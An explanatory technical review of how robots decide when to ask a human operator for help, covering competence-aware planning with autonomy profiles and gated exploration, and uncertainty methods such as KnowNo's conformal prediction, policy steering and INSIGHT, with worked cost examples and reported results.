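The weights determine how much the operator's effort counts against, for example, the robot's time. The best plan then satisfies

V(s, l) = the minimum, over every permitted pair (a, l′), of the total cost + the sum, over every possible next state, of its probability × its V

This is the earlier equation for the door, except that the planner now minimizes over autonomy levels as well as actions and takes its probabilities from the rule in the table.

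In the navigation simulation, the penalty for involving the operator in an action is 10 for manual control, 2 for approval, 1 for supervision and 0 for unsupervised operation. A refusal adds 3. An override adds 10, the same as manual control, because Basich and colleagues assume that the operator then completes the manoeuvre.

### Should the car ask or be watched?

Suppose the car reaches a junction where the autonomy profile rules out unsupervised operation. The operator objects to the manoeuvre with probability x, which means refusing if the car asks and overriding if it simply goes. After a refusal, the car takes a detour that costs 2. The expected costs are

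approval: 2 + (3 + 2) × x = 2 + 5x

supervision: 1 + 10x

The two costs are equal at x = 0.2. If the operator objects 10% of the time, supervision costs 2 and approval costs 2.5, so the car should go ahead under supervision. If the operator objects 40% of the time, supervision costs 5 and approval costs 4, so the car should ask. Manual control costs 10, more than either option in both cases.

These formulas are simplified for illustration and don't appear in the paper. The detour is invented, and the sums leave out the cost of driving and the possibility that the operator approves a manoeuvre and then overrides it. The full planner would include both and would calculate the cost of the detour from the map.

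Asking for approval makes sense when the operator is fairly likely to object and the car has a low-cost alternative. If the detour cost 6 or more, approval would never cost less than supervision, however often the operator objected. If the only alternative after a refusal were manual control, approval would cost 2 + 13x, which is always more than supervision. The car should then proceed under supervision, or hand over control at the start if the operator objects more than 90% of the time.

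Basich and colleagues define a robot's competence at an action as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the robot knew exactly how its operator responds. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and the operator. A skilled robot has low competence if its operator doesn't trust it, because the operator refuses or overrides every attempt to act alone.

In their driving simulations, approval and supervision are never the best levels given how the operator actually behaves. The simulated operators follow fixed rules, such as always objecting when the car tries to overtake on a single-lane road, with some random noise, so x is close to 0 or 1. If the operator will almost certainly object, asking for approval is pointless, and if the operator almost certainly won't, supervision wastes their attention. The intermediate levels are useful mainly while the robot is still unsure how the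 operator will respond. It starts by treating every possible signal as equally likely, which makes x equal to 0.5 in the example above, so approval has a cost of 4.5 and supervision a cost of 6.

Real operators may be less predictable than the simulated ones, and the robot may not know about everything that influences them. Approval and supervision could then remain the best choices for much longer.

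### Driving around the need for help

The planner minimizes the cost of the whole trip, so it can also choose a route on which the robot needs less help. In the navigation simulation, each turn or crossing costs 10, plus the cost of any operator involvement, which is another 10 for manual control. Suppose the direct route passes through three junctions that need manual control, while a longer one has five junctions that the car may handle unsupervised. Ignoring the roads in between, the direct route costs 3 × (10 + 10) = 60 and the longer one costs 5 × 10 = 50, so the car should take the longer route.

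The simulated car did change its routes in this way as it learned about its operator. On a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts, it came to avoid the town centre and the university campus, which had many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads.

A planner that only chose a level at each junction would miss this option. The option is convenient for the operator but lengthens the passenger's trip, so the result depends on how the designers weigh the two. If manual control had a penalty of 6 instead of 10, the direct route would total 48 and the car should go through town.

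### Limits that no saving can buy off

The autonomy profile enforces legal limits by restricting the planner to plans in which every action uses a permitted level. Friday's users could rule out actions in a similar way. A large penalty for breaking a limit would not guarantee compliance. If driving unsupervised through a school zone added a penalty of 100, the planner would still choose it whenever that avoided more than 100 in penalties elsewhere.

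Basich and colleagues give examples of limits on autonomy. A law might ban automated driving in school zones, handing control to a drowsy driver might be unethical, and a car whose sensors work badly in snow might have to leave snowy roads to a person. Other limits are tentative and apply only while the robot and the operator get used to each other. The robot can later ask permission to add a level of autonomy.

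Designers can limit a robot's autonomy even when the reason for the limit is missing from its model. For instance, they could require supervision on freezing mornings if the robot's sensors can't detect black ice. This is useful because people often know about risks that the model omits.

Limits can also conflict. If the driver is too drowsy to drive and the law requires a human to drive in school zones, the profile permits no level of autonomy there, not even manual control. The planner can avoid the zone if it knows about the problem in advance, but if the driver becomes drowsy inside the zone, the car has no permitted way to continue. The planner can rely on manual control to finish a task only where the profile permits it, so designers need to provide a fallback, such as stopping safely.

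The profile is also only as reliable as the robot's knowledge of its situation. A car that doesn't recognise a school zone will apply the limits for an ordinary street. The 2022 model assumes that the robot always knows its state. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation, extends the model to robots that can observe only part of their situation.

### Setting the profile at the start

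A designer could permit exactly one level of autonomy for each action in each situation. Planning would then be no harder than solving the domain model, but the best plan might be unavailable, perhaps permanently. Permitting every level in every situation would make the best plan available, at least according to the robot's model, but finding it would take longer and the robot might act alone where it shouldn't.

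Basich and colleagues recommend something in between, with tighter limits where failure would be more serious. A car might start with few restrictions on a motorway where tests have shown little risk, and more around pedestrians, in poor visibility or at large, busy junctions. In the navigation simulation, the car may use all four levels on a clear road, but may not operate unsupervised at junctions or behind an obstruction. In a second simulation, the car has to pass a parked truck. It starts with only manual control and supervised operation, and approval isn't an option even before it edges out.

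In the navigation simulation, only the starting profile keeps the operator involved. Turns and crossings at junctions always succeed, and unsupervised operation adds no cost, so it is the lowest-cost level at every junction. The costs don't include any harm that an unsupervised car might do at a junction, although that harm was the main reason to ask for help in the ask-or-act calculation. The truck simulation does include a very high cost for a crash.

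A designer could do without a profile if the operator reliably stopped every action that broke a limit. Basich and colleagues point out that this shifts work from the designers to the operator. A single lapse of attention could also let a forbidden action through. A profile based on early tests is also risky, since tests can make a robot look more capable than it is.

### Who supplies the cost figures?

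Basich and colleagues chose the costs in their simulations rather than measuring them on real operators. This is reasonable for testing whether the method works, but a company using such a planner would need figures for its own staff and vehicles. Some, like the minutes an operator spends on a request, are easy to measure. It is harder to say how many of those minutes should count as much as one override.

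Some systems ask for help whenever the robot's uncertainty passes a hand-tuned threshold. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) contrast this with their own approach, which minimizes an explicit cost for human effort. An explicit cost seems preferable because a hand-tuned threshold also involves a judgement about what help is worth, but makes that judgement harder to see and check.

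In the junction example, approval becomes cheaper than supervision when

x > (cost of approval − cost of supervision) / (cost of an override − cost of a refusal − cost of the detour)

With the original figures, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If the penalty for an override were 20 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 1/15, or about 7%. If the penalty were 6, the threshold would rise to 100% and the car would gain nothing by asking.

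The result is most sensitive to the cost of supervision. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold to zero, so the car should ask whenever there is any chance of an objection. A cost of 2 is plausible because an operator may need only a few seconds to approve a turn but has to watch all of it to supervise. But in the 2022 model the operator also supervises approved actions, so the cost of approval might have to rise as well.

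Errors in the planner's figures do the most harm when they are large and the operator often objects. Suppose an override costs 20, but the planner uses 10. If the operator objects 15% of the time, the car will go ahead under supervision at a true cost of 4, when asking for approval would have cost 2.75. When the figures are correct, choosing the wrong level near the threshold makes little difference. For example, if an override does cost 10 and the operator objects 25% of the time, supervision costs only 0.25 more than approval.

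The burden on the operator can also change during a shift. Basich and colleagues mention that operators can tire after repeatedly taking manual control, or get frustrated when the robot keeps changing levels. Their model can capture this only roughly, because its state includes the last level of autonomy but no earlier history. They suggest adding a model of the operator's condition.

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes the operator's attention in the planning problem, so the planner can account for how a request now will affect that attention later. If attention is falling, the best plan may be to wait, ask for confirmation or act alone.

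Their later paper, *From Proposal to Execution* (2026), also separates how a person judges a proposed action from what happens when someone carries it out. If the person refuses to authorize an action, control passes to them, whereas in the competence-aware model a refusal leaves the robot where it was. The paper acknowledges that a standard planning model could represent the same behaviour, but the separation lets a designer change the assumptions about the person's judgement in one place without rewriting the rest of the model.

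An example in that paper shows how much the choice can depend on whose costs and rewards the planner uses. A robot and a person have to choose between three bridges. Acting alone, the robot would take its favourite bridge, worth about 120. It could instead advise the person to take another bridge, worth about 132 if the person agrees. If the person refuses, they take the safe bridge, worth 16.6. Shekhar and colleagues calculate that advice is better than acting alone if the person accepts it at least 90% of the time.

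But the three values are not on the same scale. The 120 is based on the robot's rewards, and the other two are based on the person's. The 16.6 also gives little weight to later rewards because they are multiplied by 0.2, compared with 0.99 for the other two values. Shekhar and colleagues describe the valuation as illustrative. If the person's rewards and the 0.99 multiplier are used throughout, the robot's favourite bridge is worth about 85, the advised bridge 132 and the safe bridge 23. The robot should then give advice if the person accepts it at least 57% of the time.

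## How does a robot learn which level it can be trusted with?

In all of these examples, the right choice depends on how often the operator will agree, which a newly installed robot has yet to learn. A competence-aware system learns this by recording each situation, the action, the level of autonomy and the operator's response. The robot trains its feedback profile on this record to predict the next response. From overrides, it also learns where the operator tends to move it after taking over.

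At the junction, asking for approval is better than acting under supervision if the operator objects more than 20% of the time. A car with no experience starts with an estimate of 50%, as though it had already received one approval and one refusal, so it asks. If the operator approves nine of the next ten requests, the total including the two imaginary answers is 2 objections out of 12, or 17%. This is below 20%, so the car should now turn under supervision without asking.

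Learning about each junction separately would be slow. In their 2022 driving simulations, Basich and colleagues used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, so that experience at one junction could inform predictions at similar ones.

The calculation above also assumes that an operator who refuses 17% of requests would override 17% of supervised turns. The two rates could easily differ, since refusing takes one word and overriding means grabbing the wheel. The car can measure the override rate only by working under supervision, which its autonomy profile may not allow yet.

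### Permission to try a new level

Basich and colleagues' solution is gated exploration, in which the robot must ask the operator to add a level to its autonomy profile and get approval before trying it. From time to time, the robot randomly picks a level for a particular action and situation, choosing from the levels it may already use and those a single step away. It is more likely to pick levels that it expects to use fewer resources.

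With this request, the operator approves a lasting change to what the robot may do at doors of that kind, whereas in an approval-gated action the operator approves only one attempt at one door. For example, a car may start out with permission to overtake only under manual control, with approval or under supervision. After many trips, it detects that its operator hardly ever overrides it in daylight, with a clear view and little traffic, so it asks to overtake unsupervised under those conditions. The old limits still apply at night.

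Basich and colleagues call a system level-safe if its profile contains only levels that the operator would allow. They prove that a robot that starts level-safe and uses gated exploration will remain so, because a new level can enter the profile only when the operator agrees. This definition of safety depends only on what the operator would allow, so a level-safe robot may still do something dangerous if the operator would permit it.

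In the 2022 simulations, the program, rather than a person, granted permission for unsupervised operation. It did so when the estimated chance of an override was below 15% in the navigation simulation, or below 5% in the simulation of a car passing a parked truck. The simulations therefore tested a fixed rule for extending autonomy and provide no evidence about how well people would make the same decision.

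### Competence depends on the operator too

Level-optimality is the share of situations in which the robot's current plan matches its competence, which is the most efficient level of autonomy given the operator's true responses. A robot can score high even if those levels give it little autonomy. For example, if the operator refuses everything, the robot can reach 100% by handing over every action.

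Defining competence by the operator's responses means that designers don't need to pick an arbitrary pass mark, such as opening 95% of doors. But this measure is only as good as the operator's understanding of the robot. If the operator wrongly believes that a delivery robot can't see bicycles and overrides every attempt to cross a road, the robot will learn to hand over control at crossings. The operator then never sees the successful crossings that might have changed their mind.

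An operator who trusts the robot too much may be a bigger problem. The designers set the robot's estimate of how likely it is to succeed at an action, and the operator's feedback doesn't change it. If that estimate is too high and the operator approves everything, the robot will conclude that it is competent. Its failures don't correct this, because the record contains only the operator's signals.

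Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, explicitly assume that the operator understands the robot well enough to prevent any action it can't perform. They suggest training operators before deployment and giving them standard criteria for feedback. This would probably help, but much of the system's safety would then depend on the training.

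### What the convergence theorem requires

Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system's level-optimality approaches 100% as it collects more feedback. The theorem has four main conditions:

- **Stable responses.** In a given situation, the operator's chance of giving each signal for an action at a given level never changes.
- **Endless practice.** The robot keeps encountering every situation and trying every action in it.
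- **A permitted path.** The robot can reach the best level one step at a time, and the operator would allow every step. An operator who would let the robot open doors alone but never agrees to watch it would block the path from approval to unsupervised operation.
- **Exploring, then settling.** The robot uses gated exploration until it expects almost no benefit from another signal. After that it always uses the cheapest level in its profile.

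Stable responses are the least realistic of these, because people change their behavior as they get to know a robot. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the operator's responses to settle eventually if the robot's abilities stay the same. Early mistakes would then matter less as the record grew. A software update that changed how the robot drives could start the process again.

The rule for when to stop exploring also has a weakness, because it considers only one further signal at a time. Suppose the car at the junction assigns equal probability to its operator objecting 10% or 40% of the time. Asking then has an expected cost of 3.25 and supervision 3.50, so the car asks. Asking would still have the lower expected cost after one more approval or refusal, so by this rule the next answer has no value. But two approvals in a row would give supervision the lower expected cost,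 and supervision is the better level if the operator actually objects 10% of the time.

A car that wrongly predicts its operator will refuse can correct the error if it keeps asking for approval, since every request produces an answer. If it has settled on manual control, it gets no answers and may never learn that the operator would have said yes.

The theorem also doesn't establish how many signals the robot will need. If it needed a million, the result would have little practical value, so Basich and colleagues ran simulations.

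### How much feedback the simulated cars needed

In the 2022 simulations, Basich and colleagues tested how much the operator's consistency matters by sending a car along random routes through a map of Amherst with four simulated operators. Three of them followed a set of rules 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and otherwise picked one of the possible signals at random. The fourth began at 60% and improved by 10 percentage points after each route, to represent a person getting to know the car.

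With all four operators, the car reached 100% level-optimality in every situation it could reach. The 80% operator had to give roughly twice as many signals as the more consistent ones. The car learned about as efficiently from the improving operator as from those at 90% or 100%, but that operator improved fast enough to be perfectly consistent by the fifth route. A real person might take months to understand a car, or become less attentive over time.

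The threshold for granting permission also happened to suit these operators. An operator who follows the rules 80% of the time and otherwise chooses randomly between overriding and doing nothing will override about 10% of harmless actions, which is below the navigation simulation's limit of 15%. An operator who stayed at following the rules 60% of the time would override about 20%, so the car would probably never get permission to work unsupervised.

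Basich and colleagues compared the competence-aware car with one that ignored its competence when planning its route and relied on the operator to override it when necessary. On one fixed route, the competence-aware car had a much lower average cost after fewer than 40 signals. Over 100 random routes, it needed less and less feedback, while the other car's operator had to keep intervening at a steady rate.

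This is good evidence that learning about the operator is better than ignoring the operator, but weaker evidence for this particular method, because the car it was compared with could not learn at all. A simpler design that remembered where the operator had overridden it, and handed over control there next time, would have been harder to beat. But it might not have found the savings that the competence-aware car made by changing its routes.

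In the 2022 simulation of passing a parked truck, the car needed slightly more than 100 signals to learn the right level for every situation it could get into. Basich and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the stricter 5% limit on overrides. The car's average performance was close to the best possible before it had learned all the right levels, since a wrong level in a rare situation has little effect on the average.

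### When consistent answers look random

All of these results depend on the robot being able to distinguish the situations that matter to the operator. The robot described earlier can push doors open but can't pull them. If its model contains only "closed door", an operator who approves every push door and refuses every pull door seems to answer at random. The robot can still reach the best level for closed doors in general, but that may mean asking for help at doors it could open.

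Including everything the robot can sense in its model could remedy this, but it would make planning much slower. In the navigation simulation, the car could detect six features: whether a vehicle was behind it, whether one was to its left, whether one was to its right, whether it had been waiting, whether it was day or night, and which of three kinds of weather it was in. Adding all six to the model would multiply the number of combinations by 96.

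Basich and colleagues' method, iterative state space refinement, adds a feature only when the operator's answers suggest that one is missing. For the doors it works as follows:

1. The robot looks for a situation in which it can't confidently predict any response, such as a closed door where half the answers are yes.
2. It checks that bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the operator gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance of exactly five refusals in ten requests at a door the operator means to approve is about 1 in 16,000.
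3. It sets aside part of its record for testing. In the rest, it looks for unused features that help predict the operator's answers, such as the door's size, colour or opening mechanism.
4. It trains a new feedback profile with each promising feature and tests the profiles on the part it set aside.
5. If the best new profile is clearly better than the current one, the robot adds that feature to its model. "Closed door" becomes "closed push door" and "closed pull door", and the robot plans again.

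In the 2021 version, the robot set aside a quarter of the record. It scored each profile with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. A new profile had to score above 0.5 and beat the existing one by at least 0.05. This required no extra work from the operator because the robot used answers it already had.

The robot learns that the operator will say no to pushing a pull door, but not why pull doors are a problem. Its model may still predict that a push will open one. Learning the operator's answer is enough if the operator is right about the doors, so the method needs a well-informed operator.

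Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually tell apart all the situations that matter to a consistent operator, provided it can detect every feature the operator uses and keeps getting feedback everywhere. If the operator worries about black ice and the robot cannot detect it, the operator's answers will still look partly random.

### Tests with doors and impatient passengers

In the 2021 campus simulation, the robot initially had information only about the amount of traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The simulated operator also considered the visibility and pedestrian traffic at crosswalks, and the size and opening mechanism of doors. Basich and colleagues included misleading clues. In one building, for instance, each door's colour corresponded exactly to its size, so a careless method might have identified colour as something the operator cared about.

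Over 200 deliveries, the robot added the four features it needed. One was the time of day, a substitute for pedestrian traffic, which the robot couldn't measure directly. Its level-optimality reached roughly 100% across the campus, while a robot without refinement stayed near its starting 93%. That starting figure is high because most of the map was open ground, where the robot could already work unsupervised, but it did badly at doors and crosswalks. The number of signals from the operator levelled off with refinement and kept growing without it.

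The robot can only discover differences it encounters. In an earlier 2020 version of the experiment, Basich and colleagues also had the robot repeat a single route with only one crosswalk. It never learned that visibility at crosswalks mattered to the operator, because the visibility was always the same.

The 2021 paper also includes a test on a real robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot3 that had to get through push and pull doors. At first it took the shortest path and had to ask a person to open a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it went through a push door instead, but then tried another pull door because it hadn't yet learned whether the operator objected to all pull doors or only the first. After a refusal and another request for help, it switched to a longer path with only push doors. The test shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but it used only one map and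 was not a user study.

In 2022, Basich and colleagues tested refinement in the two driving simulations. Their simulated people objected over the ordinary safety rules and over concerns that the car's model initially left out.

| Simulation | Person | Main additional reasons to object |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Cautious | Any driving on a snowy night, overtaking in snow, junctions on a rainy night |
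| Navigation | Conscientious | Holding up a vehicle behind while overtaking or at a junction |
| Passing a truck | Cautious | Snow, or rain at night |
| Passing a truck | Conscientious | Stopping or edging forward with a vehicle waiting behind |
| Passing a truck | Rushed | Waiting too long, or failing to go when it has priority |

In the navigation simulation, the car with refinement reached 100% level-optimality in the situations it visited, and it added only features that the simulated person used. When passing the truck, it reached or came close to 100% with fewer than 50 signals per person.

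Without refinement, the car often settled on manual control. For example, the cautious person might drive when it snows but let the car pass the truck when it is sunny. A car that can't take the weather into account records many overrides overall and hands over control on sunny days too. It then stops receiving feedback. A low number of interventions can therefore mean either that the robot has learned well or that it has stopped acting on its own, so anyone evaluating such a system should also check how much the person is doing by hand.

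The car learned to accommodate these people even though bad weather had no effect on its driving in the simulation and the conscientious person sometimes overrode it while it was waiting safely for oncoming traffic. That may be reasonable for a passenger's comfort, but it is harder to defend if the passenger is pushing the car into a dangerous manoeuvre, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

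### Beyond a fixed, simulated operator

In the driving simulations, the researchers wrote the rules that all the operators followed and chose the features that the car could discover. Real people may have reasons that they can't explain or that no sensor can detect. After preliminary internal testing on a prototype autonomous car, Basich and colleagues concluded that a complete model is hard to build even with expert help. They also analysed overrides by two safety drivers and found that the drivers' reactions were related to different features of the situation, so a profile learned from one driver may not suit another.

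Several extensions address these problems. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) considers several operators who differ from each other and whose condition can change. According to Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, the theoretical guarantees for one operator also hold in this setting. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) treats fatigue and skill as hidden factors that affect a human operator's performance. The system accounts for them when it decides who should have control at each step.

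Feedback is also harder to use when a robot can observe only part of its situation, which the dissertation covers. Suppose a van blocks a car's view of the pavement and the operator brakes. If the operator saw a pedestrian, the car should record the override under "pedestrian present", but it can't detect whether there was one. It also can't look up its competence for a situation it is unsure about.

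The timing of feedback can cause similar confusion. An operator may brake because of what they expect the car to do next, but the original method would record this as an objection to what the car is doing now. The dissertation proposes a way to learn from such early feedback.

Other researchers have the robot assess itself more directly. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the robot evaluates its competence during a task, and a human supervisor decides whether to change the level of autonomy. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) had a robot learn to predict when perception errors would cause it to fail, and update those predictions as it worked. It had over 80% fewer navigation failures than earlier competence-aware planners that didn't use this information. Such a robot could detect a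 weakness that a trusting operator had overlooked, but it would still have to learn from the operator which actions they will allow.

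## How does a robot run by a learned model detect that it needs help?

A competence-aware robot predicts its operator's responses from a record of past responses. This works well when the robot has a short list of actions, such as pushing doors and crossing roads, but many newer robots have no such list. In some, a language model turns a plain-language instruction into a plan. In others, a vision-language-action model converts camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. These robots regularly encounter requests and objects that are not in any record, so they need another way to detect that they are about to fail.

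A model's own confidence is an unreliable sign that the robot needs help. A language model assigns a probability to each word it produces, but a word can be highly probable in a plan that won't work. Asking the model to rate its confidence may not help either. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) showed six fairly small open models pictures of simulated robots that had failed at a task, and asked for the cause. On failed grasps, one model gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 every time. Another gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Refusals to answer were also unreliable. When Pathak and Krishna moved "cannot be determined" from the bottom of the list of answers to the top, one model's refusals on failed grasps fell from 100% to between 3% and 6%.

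Some of this was due to missing information. A camera shows little about why an object slipped, and the best image classifier that Pathak and Krishna trained identified the cause 55% of the time. A classifier that used the force sensors in the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. Once they had the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause. A robot may therefore be able to check another sensor before it asks a person for help.

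### KnowNo and conformal prediction

Most current work builds on KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. KnowNo checks the model's confidence against cases where the right answer is known. It does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

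One of their examples is a robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo handles it as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.
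3. The robot keeps every option that scores at or above a threshold. These options are the prediction set.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the operator to choose from the set. The operator stops the robot if the right option isn't there.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of 400 situations that people have already labelled with the right option. For each one, the designers record the score that the model gave to the right option. If they want the prediction set to contain the right option 85% of the time, they rank the 400 scores from highest to lowest and go down to position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is 341. Suppose the score there is 0.22. With some invented scores for the microwave, the robot would do this:

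| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put in the plastic bowl | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| B. Put in the metal bowl | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| C. Put in both bowls | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| D. Open the door and wait | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Prediction set | A and B, so the robot asks | A, so the robot acts |

In the usual notation, ε is the permitted error rate (here 0.15), and each calibration case has a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the score of the right option. With the N nonconformity scores sorted from lowest to highest, the conformal quantile, q̂, is the one whose position is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Here q̂ is 0.78, and the prediction set contains every option that scores at least 1 − q̂.

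The method works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that its right option reaches the threshold is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's scores being accurate. A worse model produces a lower threshold, larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the planner still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

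The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give a lower figure. Ren and colleagues therefore tighten the threshold until they can be 99% sure of reaching 85%, which with 400 examples means aiming for roughly 89%.

Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment, because what the robot does at one step affects what it faces at the next. Ren and colleagues score each calibration sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct action at any step. If 85% of sequences pass a threshold on that score, they pass it at every step, so the threshold holds for the whole task.

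### What KnowNo guarantees

Ren and colleagues prove that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of tasks. The proof assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, that the text given to the model describes everything relevant, that the arm can carry out any plan, and that the operator always answers correctly.

"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with a simpler method, Simple Set, which adds options, starting with the most confident, until their scores reach a chosen total. With Simple Set tuned to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo, the paper counts how often each method asked for help on real robots.

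| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduces human help by 10–24% compared with methods that have no guarantee. The 24% comes from the most ambiguous simulated tasks at certain success levels. On the real robots, the reduction was 14 percentage points. When sorting food, KnowNo still asked for help at more than half of the steps, and at least once in 92% of trials, so the operator would have had to stay nearby.

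The assumption about the arm mattered in the kitchen tests. The robot had a correct plan 87% of the time, which met the target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks because the arm sometimes failed to carry out the plan.

It matters just as much whether the operator answers correctly. Pathak and Krishna simulated the operator with a script that named the true cause of a failure 80% of the time. The four models they could measure reached 70–81% accuracy when asking for help, about as high as the script's. When the script used everyday phrases instead of the wording in the list of causes, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another. KnowNo reduces this risk by offering the operator a short list, but it can't correct an operator who picks the wrong item.

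### Unclear instructions and incapable robots

A few words of explanation are enough for a robot that can't tell which of two bins its operator means, but they won't help one that keeps missing the hole when it tries to insert a block, which needs someone to guide its arm. KnowNo can't distinguish between these cases because it assumes that the arm always works. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a method that distinguishes between them, called uncertainty-aware policy steering.

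The robot's motor policy, the network that controls its movements, first proposes ten ways to proceed. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras would show, plays each one forward. A vision-language model then describes each predicted result in a sentence, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The program merges duplicates and adds "none of the above". The model scores these options against the instruction, and conformal prediction selects a set, as in KnowNo. What happens next depends on the set:

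- If it contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question in words, updates the instruction and checks again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the operator to correct its movements by hand. It later trains a small additional network on these corrections.

The vision-language model is overconfident, so its raw scores can't be used directly. Suppose the operator says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole. The model tends to choose the right-hand hole, even though the operator may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues first prompt the model to list what the operator might mean and how likely each meaning is, then to score the options under each meaning. The possibility that the operator is left-handed then raises the score of "none of the above".

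The researchers calibrated the method on 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. In one test, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, given 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. They compared the method with Forewarn, a similar method without calibration, and with two older ways of collecting corrections, HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree.

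| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Motor policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% |
| Policy steering with questions | 85% | 65% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after training on corrections | 40% | 50% |
| HG-DAgger, after training on corrections | 50% | 55% |
| Policy steering, after training on corrections | 90% | 80% |

Policy steering also needed fewer corrections. On the cup task, the operator intervened in 6% of time steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. On the block-insertion task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. However, Yuan and colleagues counted a question in words as a single time step, though a person would take much longer to read and answer one. HG-DAgger also requires somebody to watch the robot the whole time, which these figures don't count.

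The results are encouraging, but each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the trials are weak evidence of how the robot would handle new wording. The guarantee also assumes that the world model predicts correctly and that the descriptions are accurate.

The kinds of failure changed, which the success rates don't show. Before training on corrections, the robot took a wrong action in 10% of the ambiguous trials and rightly asked for physical help in another 25%. After training, it never asked for physical help and took a wrong action in 20%. The increase in wrong actions is only from two trials to four, so it could be chance, but a higher success rate doesn't rule out more wrong actions.

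ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, belongs to the same family as the two DAgger methods but is designed around limiting demands on the operator's time. The designer sets a budget for human interventions, and the robot sets its threshold for asking to stay within it. With a budget of 5% of steps, for example, it would ask in the 5% of situations that seem most unfamiliar or risky. This protects the operator from constant requests but doesn't limit the number of failures. If the robot needs help in 20% of situations, a 5% budget means it gets no help in most of them.

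### Signals from inside a motor policy

Policy steering is slow and elaborate because it has to simulate and describe each movement. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) takes a more direct approach. Its robot used π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model that produces movements as a string of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Each token comes with a probability distribution, which INSIGHT uses to predict whether the robot needs help.

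For every token, the system calculates four numbers: the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens), how improbable the chosen token was, and two estimates meant to separate ambiguity in the data from gaps in what the model has learned. A small network with about 300,000 parameters takes the whole sequence as input and outputs the probability that the robot needs help at that step.

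Karli and colleagues trained one version on "strong" labels, for which an expert marked every step where the robot was making no progress. They trained another on "weak" labels, which recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded. To produce the data, a robot arm in a toy kitchen made 160 attempts at four familiar tasks and 469 more with moved or unfamiliar objects. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a threshold on a single score per step, such as entropy, aiming to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help.

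| Setting | Method | Steps needing help that it caught | Requests that were justified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | INSIGHT, strong labels | 78% | 80% | 89% |
| Familiar | Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% | 48% |
| Changed objects | INSIGHT, strong labels | 43% | 73% | 69% |
| Changed objects | Conformal threshold on entropy | 75% | 45% | 50% |

In the familiar setting, the conformal threshold met its guarantee and caught about 80% of the steps where the robot needed help. But two out of three requests were unnecessary, because the threshold limits missed requests, not false alarms. Karli and colleagues conclude that uncertainty in these models develops over time, so a method needs to track it across steps rather than reduce it to one number.

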